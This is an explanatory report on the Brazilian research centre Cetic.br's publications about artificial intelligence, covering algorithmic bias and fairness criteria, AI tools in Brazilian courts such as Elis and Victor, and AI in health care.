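# Cetic.br's Internet Sectoral Overview and Sectoral Studies on artificial intelligence and ethics

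## What Cetic.br publishes on artificial intelligence

Cetic.br, the Regional Center for Studies on the Development of the Information Society, has run surveys since 2005 and produces national statistics on how Brazilians use digital technology. Since 2018 it has also published essays, interviews and book-length studies on artificial intelligence (AI), most of them in a quarterly bulletin, the *Internet Sectoral Overview* (in Portuguese, *Panorama Setorial da Internet*; below, the Overview). The contributors include a start-up founder, academics, lawyers, federal officials and the centre's own staff, so the bulletin does not represent a single position.

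### The institutions behind the bulletin

Cetic.br is the measurement department of NIC.br, the Brazilian Network Information Center, a private non-profit body that runs the .br domain and distributes Internet addresses in Brazil. NIC.br carries out the decisions of CGI.br, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, which includes members from government, business, academia and civil society. Since 2012 Cetic.br has also been a UNESCO Category 2 Centre, operating under UNESCO's auspices without being part of UNESCO. That role extends its remit to Latin America and Portuguese-speaking Africa.

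Income from domain names largely funds Cetic.br's work. In Cetic.br's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), NIC.br's chief executive, Demi Getschko, credits the income of Registro.br, the registry for .br addresses, with sustaining the group's research and data production. Brazil had about 4.0 million .br names in October 2018 and 5.6 million in March 2026. This income makes Cetic.br less dependent than most research centres on a ministry's yearly budget or on sponsorship from technology companies.

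### What an issue looks like

The October 2018 issue, the first on AI, runs to about twenty pages. It opens with an article, *Artificial Intelligence in perspective* (Bigonha, 2018), which explains the technology and then the precautions its builders should take. Carolina Bigonha is a data scientist who co-founded Hekima, a Brazilian company that sells AI systems. Two interviews follow. Sara Rendtorff-Smith, who led applied research on AI policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, talks about governance, and Eduardo Magrani, a lawyer at the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, talks about ethics and legislation.

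The next section is a report on domain registrations around the world, which is unrelated to AI. It appears in every issue, whatever the theme, and reflects the bulletin's ties to Brazil's domain registry. The last pages are a glossary of eight terms, including fairness, accountability and Brazil's data protection law.

Later issues keep this structure and add to it. The April 2026 issue has two articles instead of one, and it replaces the glossary with a page of Cetic.br's own survey results on how many public bodies have an information security plan.

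A piece in the Overview is only as reliable as its author's reasoning and references. Bigonha's article ends with six references that a reader can check. The interviews have a few explanatory footnotes but no reference list, so the reader has to take on trust Rendtorff-Smith's figure of more than 60 American police departments using predictive systems. The interviewers mostly ask open questions and do not challenge the answers. In April 2026 they invited Stefaan Verhulst, a data governance researcher at New York University, to explain the merits of a handbook he had co-written. The Overview also contains small errors. Bigonha dates machine learning to the 1980s, although Arthur Samuel was already using the term for a draughts-playing program in 1959. The essays are still a good record of what informed people were arguing at a given date, but they are a poor source for how often anything happens.

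### The basic terms

Bigonha's article also introduces terms that readers need for the later issues. *Machine learning* is a way of getting a computer to perform a task without writing out the rules, as a person would in ordinary programming. Instead, a person supplies examples, and the computer works out a rule that fits them.

Bigonha uses the example of a system that recognises whether a photograph contains a person or a dog. The *training data* are the photographs it learns from, each labelled with the right answer. The *training algorithm* is the learning procedure. In the most common methods, it guesses what a photograph shows, measures how far off the guess was, adjusts a large set of internal numbers to make the next guess slightly better, and repeats this many times. The *trained model* is the final set of numbers together with the calculation that uses them. Given a new photograph,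 it returns "person" or "dog". Other kinds of learning don't need labelled answers, because the program looks for groupings in unlabelled data or learns from rewards for its actions.

Chatbots fit the same description. Their training data are mostly text, and they first learn to predict what comes next in a passage.

Many writers use "algorithm" for both the procedure that learns and the model it produces, a confusion that returns whenever the subject is bias. Bigonha's diagram of an image classifier does this too, showing data and known results going into a computer and an "algorithm" coming out. Yet the same training algorithm produces different models from different photographs. If a model recognises some people badly, the fault may lie in the choice of examples rather than in the learning procedure. It may also lie in what the builders counted as success, or in a use nobody planned for.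 Bigonha names data, success and use as the three points where people intervene in such a system.

### Books and surveys

Cetic.br's other two formats are based on fieldwork. *Sectoral Studies* is a book series that NIC.br launched in 2016. Cetic.br's catalogue lists nine volumes since 2019, including three on AI in culture (September 2022), healthcare (September 2024) and education (November 2025).

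The education volume, for example, combines original research with chapters by outside contributors. Researchers from Cetic.br and from Cebrap, a social research institute in São Paulo, held long interviews with specialists from government, universities, companies, civil society and school management. They also ran focus groups with upper secondary teachers and students from public and private schools in São Paulo and Recife. Among the outside contributors, Flora Ariza of the University of São Paulo reviews the literature, and Diogo Moyses of the International Telecommunication Union sets out options for public policy in the closing chapter.

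The culture volume centers on a similar study. *An analysis of Artificial Intelligence uses and its implications for cultural diversity* (Lima, Jereissati et al., 2022) examined how Brazil's culture sector uses AI. The project's researchers interviewed artists' representatives and other cultural agents, institutions and digital platforms. According to Cetic.br's *Research investigates the use of AI in the Brazilian culture sector* (2022), AI was still rare in the sector, except where the big platforms used it to distribute content.

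Interviews and focus groups are useful for finding reasons, worries and habits that survey designers would not have thought to ask about, but they cannot be used to measure what share of Brazilian teachers has a given habit. Students from two large cities do not represent a country with thousands of rural schools, and people who agree to spend an afternoon discussing AI may care about it more than their colleagues do.

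Shares and totals come from the information and communication technology (ICT) surveys, the recurring studies for which Cetic.br is best known. Five of these surveys are annual, covering households, children, schools, health facilities and companies, and others are less frequent. The annual report gives the number of interviews for 2025 as 53,842 on one page and 53,284 on another.

For *TIC Saúde 2024* (2024), Cetic.br's health survey, researchers drew a sample from an official register of 129,728 health facilities and questioned managers at 2,057 of them by telephone or web form. They weighted the answers to represent the whole country and estimated that 4% of facilities, or about 4,800, used AI.

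The 4% figure is up from 3% in 2023. If the 2,057 facilities are treated as a simple random sample, the margin of error on 4% is a little under one percentage point either way, and the 2023 figure has its own margin, so the rise is hardly bigger than chance could produce. In the same survey, 17% of physicians with a computer at work reported using generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. The 17% and the 4% aren't directly comparable, because managers answered for their institutions and physicians answered for themselves, and a physician can use a chatbot even if the hospital hasn't adopted any AI. Neither figure measures whether the tools helped patients.

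The formats are most useful together. The education book presents teachers' and students' own accounts of how they use AI. Cetic.br's table *Escolas que possuem guia de orientações sobre o uso de inteligência artificial*, from the 2025 schools survey, shows that only 22% of schools had written guidance on using AI. In culture, the interviews came first, and by 2024 Cetic.br's survey of museums, libraries and theatres included a question about whether each institution used AI.

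### The AI issues from 2018 to 2026

After the 2018 issue, the Overview did not cover artificial intelligence for a year and a half. Cetic.br then devoted all four issues of 2020 to it. The first, Cetic.br's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dealt with fairness and justice, and the second with health. The third opened with *Education in Contemporary Times* (Gonsales and Amiel, 2020), written while the pandemic had closed schools and they were teaching over platforms that large technology companies supplied free of charge. The fourth was Cetic.br's *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2020).

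Cetic.br returned to the theme in May 2024 with *O cenário atual de desenvolvimento da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (Brandão, 2024), on the state of AI development in the country. At the end of that year, *Inteligência Artificial e mercado de trabalho* (Cetic.br, 2024) covered jobs again. The most recent AI issue, on data governance, opens with *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Executivo Federal* (Santos, Cerqueira et al., 2026), which describes AI in the federal administration.

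Issues usually go online some weeks after the month on the cover, so their dates vary between citations. The table gives the online date, and the cover month where it differs.

| Online | Year and number | Theme | Main contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 November 2018 (cover: October) | 10, no. 2 | AI and ethics | Bigonha; Sara Rendtorff-Smith; Eduardo Magrani |
| 25 June 2020 (cover: May) | 12, no. 1 | Fairness, justice and consequences | Diogo Cortiz; Luiz Fernando Martins Castro |
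| 8 September 2020 | 12, no. 2 | Health | Various authors |
| 10 November 2020 (cover: October) | 12, no. 3 | Education and childhood | Gonsales and Amiel |
| 23 December 2020 | 12, no. 4 | Work | Various authors |
| 14 May 2024 | 16, no. 1 | AI development in Brazil | Brandão; Brazilian Academy of Sciences; Luiz Alexandre Reali Costa |
| 18 December 2024 (cover: November) | 16, no. 4 | The labour market | Various authors |
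| 29 April 2026 | 18, no. 1 | Data governance | Santos and colleagues; Daniel Insulza, Zachary Nichols and Georgina Núñez; Stefaan Verhulst |

The AI category in the online catalogue of Cetic.br's *Internet Sectoral Overview* has no issue from 2021, 2022 or 2023. This doesn't prove that Cetic.br published no AI issue in those years, because the category also lacks the issues of May 2020, May 2024 and April 2026, which clearly belong there. Still, no AI issue from those three years has turned up elsewhere, and the 2022 culture book seems to be Cetic.br's main publication on AI from that period. The newest issue in the *Overview*'s general listing, from July 2026, is about the robustness and security of the Internet.

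Five of the eight issues in the series came out before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In them, "AI" mostly means systems that sort, score and recognise, such as a program that rates a loan applicant, rather than systems that write.

AI also appears in issues on other subjects. In 2025, when no issue was devoted to AI, the Overview published a United Nations committee's article on AI and climate action in developing countries, an interview with the physicist Paulo Artaxo about AI and climate models, and an essay on media literacy and generative AI by Divina Frau-Meigs of Sorbonne Nouvelle University.

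### Who writes, and how independent they are

Cetic.br's staff edit the Overview and invite most of the contributors. Many are outsiders with a professional stake in the subject, such as Bigonha in 2018. Others work inside the institution. Diogo Cortiz is a researcher at Ceweb.br, NIC.br's centre for web technologies. Luiz Fernando Martins Castro, a lawyer, sat on the board of CGI.br. Rodrigo Brandão, who wrote the lead article of May 2024, works at Cetic.br and is one of the Overview's editors.

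Essays by contributors with these ties are not official positions. The April 2026 issue carries a notice that the authors' opinions do not necessarily reflect those of NIC.br or CGI.br, as do NIC.br's *Artificial intelligence and culture* (2022) and *Artificial intelligence in education* (2025). There is also no sign that Cortiz or Castro needed the committee's approval for their arguments. But such contributors are not independent sources, so if Cortiz agrees with a Cetic.br report, that is weaker evidence than agreement from someone unconnected to the institution. The choice of contributors also shapes the debate, and an issue with two articles and one interview is not a representative sample of Brazilian opinion.

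The tie matters most when contributors describe their own work, as Santos and colleagues do. They are officials of the federal digital government secretariat, and their article presents the AI unit it coordinates. Cetic.br is a partner of that unit and advises on the yearly questionnaire about AI that federal bodies fill in, and on publishing the results through OBIA, the Brazilian observatory that gathers data on AI. Much of the evidence is self-reported by government bodies. To their credit, the officials disclose the partnership and report unfavourable figures, including that 118 of the 234 bodies that answered had no defined body to oversee their AI projects. Their optimism about the programme's effects deserves more caution because they offer no outside evaluation of it.

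## Algorithmic bias, fairness and decisions by courts

The October 2018 and May 2020 issues of the Overview contain the series' main arguments about algorithmic bias, meaning systematically worse or unfair results for some groups of people. The contributors disagree about how bias gets into a system. This matters because a hospital or court won't fix the bias if it looks for the cause in the wrong place.

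### Where the fault gets in

Bigonha gives an example for each of the three points where people intervene. The example for data is a widely used collection of face photographs in which about 75% of the pictures show men and more than 80% show white people. The example for the definition of success is a credit model, which could differ depending on whether the lender aims for the highest profit, the most borrowers or the most people who repay. The example for use is image recognition, which can describe a picture to a blind person, but researchers have also used it to guess people's sexual orientation from their faces.

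In the opening article of the May 2020 issue, Cortiz (2020) attributes bias mainly to data. On this view, the training algorithm is neutral, and the trained model gets its bias from the training examples.

The same article predicted that machines would probably not surpass human intelligence soon, "perhaps not even in the 21st century". By late 2026, forecasters generally gave much earlier dates.

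Magrani denies that algorithms are neutral, because programmers put values into what they build. He asks which values these are, and who is responsible when an autonomous machine does harm that its maker did not foresee. He criticizes the way efficiency drives technical progress in Brazil, and argues for law guided by human rights, including the privacy, security and dignity that the Constitution protects. He also wants the law to take account of "non-human agents", but does not explain what duties would follow.

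Cortiz and Magrani disagree partly because they use the same term differently. Cortiz means the learning procedure, while Magrani means the whole product, including everything its makers decided, so someone could accept both statements. The main question is whether a system can be biased when nothing is wrong with its data.

Rendtorff-Smith thinks people introduce errors when they select data, and also when they make design choices and decide who bears which burdens. She wants investigators to be able to audit systems after something goes wrong, and the people a system affects to take part in its design, testing and audit. Nnenna Nwakanma of the World Wide Web Foundation, writing from the perspective of people who got Internet access late or still have none, asks whose data is missing.

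Facial analysis is the standard example of a data problem, and the evidence is good, though less clear-cut than in Bigonha's account. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The worst had an error rate of 34.7% on darker-skinned women, while none exceeded 0.8% on lighter-skinned men. The researchers had no access to the companies' training data, so Bigonha's explanation, that it contained too few examples of Black women, is a plausible inference rather than a measured result. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2019, Microsoft's error rate on darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%. Microsoft said it had both expanded its training data and improved the classifier.

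### When the data are accurate and the target is wrong

A health-care case separates the two explanations better. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (*Science*, 2019), studied a commercial program that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. The program gave each patient a risk score and automatically put forward those in the top 3%.

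The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. A Black patient therefore had to be considerably sicker to get the same help, although the program did not use race as an input.

The bias arose because the developers wanted to find people who needed care but trained the program to predict how much each patient would cost. It predicted cost well, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white ones, so the scores understated how much care Black patients needed. The researchers cite poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors among the likely reasons for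 the lower spending.

They then trained new models on the same hospital's records, changing only what each model predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top-scoring group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Working with the developer, the researchers also built a score that combined health and cost, which cut their measure of the bias by 84%.

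Cost records are also data, and they reflect unequal care, so Cortiz's view could be defended. But the usual repairs to data would not have helped, because the records were accurate and covered both groups. Collecting more of them would only have made the program better at predicting the wrong thing. Bigonha's second point, the definition of success, describes the fault much better. Nwakanma's question is also useful here, because care that a patient never received leaves no bill and often no diagnosis. A count of chronic conditions therefore probably still understates how sick some Black patients were.

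Later research found that the training procedure itself can also affect fairness. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), studied a training method that protects privacy by capping how much any one example can change the model and then adding random noise. The model learns less from unusual examples, because they would have changed it most. Accuracy fell overall, and most for groups with few examples. Hooker and colleagues, in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), shrank image models by removing most of their internal numbers. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but errors rose disproportionately on under-represented groups. Ganesh and colleagues showed in *On the Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) that even the order of the training examples can affect fairness between groups.

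In the privacy and compression experiments, the data already contained few examples of some groups, so the training choices mostly worsened an existing weakness. Learning procedures can differ in how they spread errors across groups, even though Cortiz is right that they have no prejudices of their own. A team that checks only its data will miss these differences.

### Why one fairness criterion cannot settle the matter

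A team with good data, a sensible target and a careful training method still has to decide what a fair result would be. Cortiz takes an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which three children want the same flute. One is the only child who can play it, another is poor and has no other toys, and the third made it. Someone who cares most about the enjoyment the flute will bring would give it to the player, an egalitarian would choose the poor child, and someone who thinks people own what they make would choose the maker. All three have serious reasons, and more information about the flute wouldn't settle the dispute.

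Risk scores raise a similar problem, and here arithmetic makes it exact. Suppose a program labels some defendants "high risk", meaning likely to commit another crime. One reasonable demand is that the label should mean the same thing for every group: if 60% of the Black defendants with the label go on to reoffend, so should 60% of the white ones. Another is that people who would not reoffend should face the same chance of a wrong label, whatever their group. Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), showed how the two demands are tied together:

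FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

- **p**, the base rate, is the share of a group that reoffends.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who do reoffend.
- **TPR**, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program labels high risk.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the program labels high risk anyway.

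The formula can be worked out by counting people. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 50%, a PPV of 0.6 and a TPR of 0.7, 500 people reoffend and the program labels 350 of them. Those 350 are 60% of everyone labeled, so the program also labels about 233 of the 500 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 47%. In a second group of 1,000 with the same PPV and TPR but a base rate of 20%, the program labels 140 of the 200 who reoffend and about 93 of the 800 who do not, a false positive rate of about 12%. A person who does not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be wrongly labeled in the first group, even though the program's PPV and TPR are the same in both.

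The team could make the false positive rates equal. But if it kept PPV at 0.6 and lowered the first group's rate to 12%, the program would catch only about 18% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 70% of the second group's. Unless base rates are equal or the program makes no false accusations, PPV, the false positive rate and the share of reoffenders caught cannot all be equal across the two groups.

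This is roughly what happened with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. Both Cortiz and Bigonha refer to the investigation of it by the news organisation ProPublica, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016). The reporters followed more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, for two years after their scores. Their main analysis, which counted medium and high scores together as higher risk, gave these results:

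| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk label (FPR) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Reoffended, but had a low-risk label | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Had a higher-risk label and did reoffend (PPV) | 63% | 59% |
| Reoffended within two years (p) | 51% | 39% |

A summary that says only that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants matches the first two rows of the table but omits the third, on which its developer, Northpointe, based its defence. The program's overall accuracy was similar for both groups, with mistakes in opposite directions, so it would also be wrong to say that it was mistaken twice as often about Black defendants. Much of the gap in false positive rates comes from the difference in base rates. With the Black defendants' PPV and TPR and the white defendants' base rate, the formula gives a false positive rate of about 27%.

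Bigonha presents COMPAS as an example of biased training data. ProPublica's reporters did not examine the data behind the score, so their results can't show whether that data was biased. The outcome data does have a problem, though, because the reporters, like the program's developers, had to count new arrests or charges, and not all crimes lead to an arrest. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, as Rendtorff-Smith says they have, the 51% and 39% figures partly reflect policing. Arrests are a proxy for crime here, much as cost was a proxy for need in the health-care case.

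The choice between criteria is still not arbitrary. When a wrong label can keep someone in jail, there is a strong case for caring most about false positives. But somebody has to make that case openly, because a developer and a defendant who use different criteria can disagree about whether a score is fair and both be right.

### What a judge may hand over

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis asked the Wisconsin Supreme Court to overturn his six-year prison sentence because the judge had considered his COMPAS score. He had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. He argued that he could not challenge the score because its developer kept its workings secret. The court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required written warnings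 about their limits.

Isabela Ferrari, a Brazilian federal judge, calls opacity a "meta risk" in the May 2020 issue. If nobody can see how a system reaches its results, it is hard to tell whether it has other faults. In the Loomis case, the opacity of the COMPAS system was a commercial decision and perhaps unnecessary. Dressel and Farid, in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), matched the accuracy of COMPAS with a simple formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions.

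Ferrari nevertheless supports automating small money claims. Castro is stricter and argues that judges must never delegate the duties that the Constitution gives them. Letting people who lose an automated ruling take it to a judge would bring the two views closer, but they would still conflict because no judge would review a ruling unless someone complained. Ferrari has a practical point, since someone with a small claim may lose more from years of waiting than from a slightly higher risk of error. But small sums matter more to poor people, who are also less likely to appeal.

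Brazil's current rules are closer to Castro's position. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of the courts, replaced its 2020 rules on AI with *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025). Judges may use generative AI as an aid but not as an independent decision-maker, and they remain fully responsible for every ruling, with no exception for small claims. Courts may not base a ruling on tools that predict crime or reoffending from people's traits or behaviour, so a Brazilian judge could not rely on a COMPAS score as the Wisconsin judge did.

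The resolution also takes a position on the dispute about data by defining discriminatory bias according to its result, whether or not that result comes from the data or the training. Courts must withdraw a tool if they find bias in it that they cannot remove.

The provisions on openness and participation are weaker. A judge who drafts a ruling with generative AI may choose whether to mention this in the text, although the court's internal system must record it. Courts must involve the public in assessing high-risk tools, but only "whenever possible". The national oversight committee includes representatives of lawyers, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society, who may speak but not vote. CNJ's *Resolução nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* (2026) added a third council member to the committee but did not give these representatives a vote. This gives affected people a much smaller role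 than Rendtorff-Smith wanted.

### Elis and Victor

The rules now apply to 157 projects in 43 courts, according to CNJ's *Mapeamento de projetos e iniciativas de inteligência artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025). The May 2020 issue describes two of the earliest tools.

Elis, an AI system, sorts suits over unpaid municipal taxes in Recife for the state court of Pernambuco. According to 2020 figures, it sorted almost 70,000 cases in 15 days, work that had taken 11 staff 18 months, and was over 96% accurate. At that accuracy, up to about 2,800 cases could contain an error.

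Elis's accuracy varied by task, so the single percentage needs qualifying. *Algoritmos de inteligência artificial e decisão jurídica*, a 2022 study of Elis by Stamford da Silva and Luckwu, reports that it was 94% accurate at spotting mismatched personal details, 96% for debts too old to collect, 98% for faulty debt certificates and 99% for cases in the wrong court. At those rates, running all four checks on all 69,351 cases would produce about 9,000 errors, some of them in the same case.

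Accuracy also doesn't show who is harmed by the errors. If only 4% of the debts were too old to collect, a program that never flagged one would be 96% accurate but find none of them. Missing an old debt leaves a resident facing a suit that should not continue, while a false flag may cost the city money. Bigonha warned in 2018 that accuracy is not always the best measure of success.

Human review is a safeguard, but it takes time. If the same 11 people had checked every case within those 15 days, each would have had to review about 420 cases a day, at little more than a minute per case. Taking longer would reduce the saving.

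Stamford da Silva and Luckwu call themselves positive enthusiasts and rely partly on informal conversations with the people who built and used Elis. But they report a plausible benefit, that the city's lawyers began to stop filing the kinds of faulty suit Elis kept flagging. They also note that the biggest delays come from finding debtors and their property, which faster sorting does not speed up.

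By 2022 the Pernambuco court, TJPE, had made Elis available to every other Brazilian court through Sinapses, the judiciary's shared platform for AI models. There is little public information about Elis's performance after that. In its review of 2024, TJPE said that its AI always works under human supervision, but this is a statement of policy and doesn't include an error rate.

The Supreme Court, which is not bound by CNJ's rules, uses Victor. The court groups appeals under numbered legal questions called themes, and Victor suggests which theme a new appeal belongs to. According to the 2020 figures, this task took a person 44 minutes and Victor five seconds. Victor then covered 23 of 1,065 themes, or about 2%, but these were among the most common, so they accounted for far more than 2% of the work.

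For *O sistema Victor e a abertura institucional do Supremo Tribunal Federal*, Coelho (2025) sent Brazil's Supreme Federal Court 11 questions about its Victor system. The court answered in writing in June 2025, after more than a month of reminders and a referral to the ombudsman. Victor was fully in operation, and the University of Brasília, which had helped build it, was no longer involved. The system was about 90% accurate on the themes with the most appeals and was automatically disabled for rare ones. An analyst had to check each suggestion, so Victor saves less time than the drop from 44 minutes to five seconds implies.

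Coelho worries that appeals on a switched-off theme might escape the court's filter. This seems unlikely, since the court says an analyst can still classify them by hand. The complaint about secrecy is stronger. The court said it publishes no performance report because Victor only makes suggestions, but a wrong suggestion can mislead a busy analyst, and about one in ten is wrong even on the common themes. The court keeps a record of Victor's suggestions and said it could open the code to auditors if its senior management ordered it.

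## Artificial intelligence in health

Medicine has a stricter tradition of testing tools than the courts do. Researchers test a tool on new patients, publish its error rate and, ideally, run a trial to see whether people do better with it. Cetic.br's 2020 issue and 2024 book on AI in health both include complaints that too little of this testing happens.

### Forecasting COVID-19

In the August 2020 issue, NIC.br's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in health* (2020), Edson Amaro Jr and colleagues at Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein, a private non-profit hospital in São Paulo, describe COVID-19 tools for three time horizons. One gave a patient a risk score the same day, and another made forecasts for the next 15 days. For the longer term, the team ran simulations with the SEIR model, a standard tool of epidemiology.

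SEIR divides a population into four groups: susceptible people, who can still catch the disease; exposed people, who have caught it but cannot yet pass it on; infectious people; and removed people, who have recovered or died. Each day the model moves some people to the next group. The key step is the first:

new infections per day = β × S × I / N

Here S and I are the numbers of susceptible and infectious people, N is the total population, and β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. Multiplying β by the average number of days a person is infectious gives the basic reproduction number, R₀.

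Amaro and colleagues caution that SEIR tends to overestimate the size of epidemics. The basic version keeps the transmission rate β fixed and assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, but people stay at home when they hear that hospitals are filling up. With an R₀ of 2.5 and no change in behaviour, the model predicts that about 89% of the population will eventually be infected. If people cut their contacts by 40% throughout the epidemic, the figure is about 58%, so a planner who ignored the change would prepare for an epidemic about 50% larger than the real one.

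The team also warned that prediction models need external validation, which means testing them on patients from a different place or period than those in the training data. A model can perform well at its original hospital because it relies on local patterns, such as which ward takes the sickest patients, that don't apply elsewhere. The warning drew on *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2020), a continually updated review of 66 COVID-19 prediction models.

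The later versions support the warning. By the fourth update, the reviewers had assessed 606 new models, or new tests of existing models, for predicting who would catch COVID-19 or how patients would fare. They rated 545 at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in the study could have distorted the results, and 29 at low risk. The most common flaws were too few patients and poor checks of performance.

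Models that predict whether a patient will deteriorate are usually judged by the C index, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who deteriorates than to one who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. In the studies at low risk of bias, newly developed models scored between 0.77 and 0.93, and models under external validation scored between 0.56 and 0.78. These were not all the same models, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much performance falls on new patients. But a hospital that bought a model based on its developers' figures could easily have found it less accurate than expected.

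### Contact tracing apps

The same issue has an article by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, about phone apps that warn people who have been near someone with COVID-19. A government that wanted such an app had to make three main choices.

One choice was whether to make the app voluntary or mandatory. A mandatory app reaches more people, but the government has to enforce it, and not everybody has a smartphone. Another choice was between Bluetooth and GPS. Bluetooth detects nearby phones without recording where they are, although its signal can pass through walls that block the virus. GPS records locations, which helps to find outbreaks but reveals much more about a person's life, and it works badly indoors.

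The last choice was whether to store the records of contacts centrally or on each phone. Central storage gives health officials a better view of the epidemic, but people have to trust the government not to use the data for anything else. Singapore's government, for example, had promised to use the data only for contact tracing, then admitted in January 2021 that the police could obtain it for criminal investigations.

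The article also discusses the best-known number in that debate, 60% adoption. Researchers at Oxford University had simulated an app and estimated that it could stop the epidemic if roughly that share of the population used it. Many people took this as the minimum for an app to be worth having, but the Oxford team later corrected them, explaining that an app with fewer users would still prevent some infections.

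The misunderstanding is easy to explain, because an alert works only if both people have the app. If users and non-users mix at random, 60% adoption covers 36% of contacts and 28% adoption covers only about 8%. But 8% of contacts can still be a lot of people. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Wymant, Ferretti, Tsallis and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the app for England and Wales, which about 28% of the population used regularly, prevented 284,000 cases by one method and 594,000 by another in about its first three months. Both estimates have wide margins of error, but neither is close to zero.

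### Whom the 2024 study interviewed

Cetic.br's book on health, *Inteligência artificial na saúde* (NIC.br, 2024), centres on a qualitative study by Graziela Castello, Monise Picanço, Priscila Vieira and Rodrigo Brandão. Between August and December 2023, the team interviewed 28 people by video call for about an hour each. Six worked in universities and research centres, six in hospitals, clinics and laboratories, six in technology companies and health insurers, and five in government. The other five were doctors and nurses who already used AI with patients.

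The researchers first compiled a list of 93 names from publications, events, media coverage and recommendations. They looked for leaders and specialists with a public profile on the subject, and took only one person from each organisation. They found the doctors and nurses by asking the other interviewees to suggest someone, because there was too little public information about who was using these tools.

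The researchers left out institutions with no AI activity, as well as patients and patients' associations. They say this bias was deliberate, since they wanted people who could speak from experience. The choice is reasonable for mapping a new field, but it partly explains the optimism they found, because people who have staked their careers on medical AI usually think it is worthwhile.

### The hopes

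Even these enthusiasts thought Brazil was at an early stage. One academic put the country at two or three out of ten. Others complained that it had become fashionable for companies to call ordinary automation AI, or to want AI before they know what they would use it for. Several thought Brazil lagged less in health than in other fields, because strict rules and the need for testing slow every country down. They considered radiology the most advanced specialty, partly because manufacturers now build AI into imaging equipment.

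The main hope for patients was better care in places with few specialists. In many Brazilian towns a single doctor makes decisions in every specialty, and the interviewees expected AI to give that doctor something like a specialist's advice. They also expected doctors and nurses to spend less time on forms. One interviewee described a doctor with five minutes to read a long electronic record and ten to see the patient, and wanted software to summarise the record. The interviewees expected hospitals and other providers to manage beds, queues and supplies better, and thought public health officials might spot outbreaks sooner.

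Cetic.br's *Survey concludes that, despite still nascent use, there is optimism about AI* (2024) describes health projects already under way. Companies were concentrating on generative AI, including chatbots for patients, and on tools for reading medical images. Hospitals had projects in diagnosis and management. Universities were developing algorithms suited to Brazil's diverse population, while public bodies were still mostly digitising data and getting their systems to exchange it.

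The interviewees saw SUS, Brazil's public health system, as the country's great advantage. It serves a huge and varied population and records the care it provides, so it could supply training data that few countries can match. A model trained only on data from private hospitals would reflect the illnesses and treatment of richer patients. SUS data could at least partly correct this bias.

But the advantage is still mostly potential. One interviewee gave the example of a program to detect breast cancer. Even if SUS handed over every mammogram it has, the developer would not know which women had cancer. To train the program, someone has to link each mammogram to the biopsy result and preferably to what happened to the woman afterwards. These records sit in separate systems, and doctors write their notes in different ways. Another interviewee said that the Ministry of Health alone had more than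 800 databases, most of which could not exchange information.

Money and staff are short too. A municipal health secretary near São Paulo wanted to hire a data specialist but found that one would cost R$25,000, as much as five nurses.

### The risks, and who raised them

Interviewees discussed risks mainly when asked about them. Some said the biggest risk was falling behind, and one objected to a bill in Congress that would have classed health AI as high-risk regardless of its use. These responses reflect who was interviewed as much as the technology, and a group that included patients would probably have raised risks sooner.

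When pressed, the interviewees worried most often about leaks of patient data. Most thought that the LGPD, Brazil's data protection law, regulated data collection reasonably well but left later uses unclear. One unresolved question was who owns new information that a company's program produces about a patient. One public official pointed out that combining enough anonymous records can identify a person.

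They also feared that models would work worse for groups with little data and so widen the inequalities that AI is supposed to reduce. More data would help with this, but not with every kind of bias. The American program, for example, was biased because it used cost as a stand-in for medical need. Other worries were that doctors might follow a recommendation without checking it, and that nobody knew who would be responsible for a mistake.

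One interviewee from the private sector asked who was measuring results. A drug has to go through several phases of testing, the interviewee said, while a developer can simply install a program and leave it there. A program can read a scan correctly without improving the patient's health, which is the result that matters.

Heimar Marin, a retired professor of health informatics and the scientific coordinator of Cetic.br's health survey, wrote the book's prologue and makes the same criticism of researchers. Many of them split one large set of records in two, build a model on the bigger part, test it on the rest, and then compare algorithms to see which scores best. Marin finds that external validation is still rare and that studies of clinical impact are only beginning, four years after Amaro and colleagues gave their warning.

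Marin describes the "expert systems" that researchers built from the 1970s, such as MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics by applying rules supplied by specialists. Doctors usually had to interrupt the examination to consult these separate programs, and Marin thinks their poor integration with patient records helps explain why medical AI later declined.

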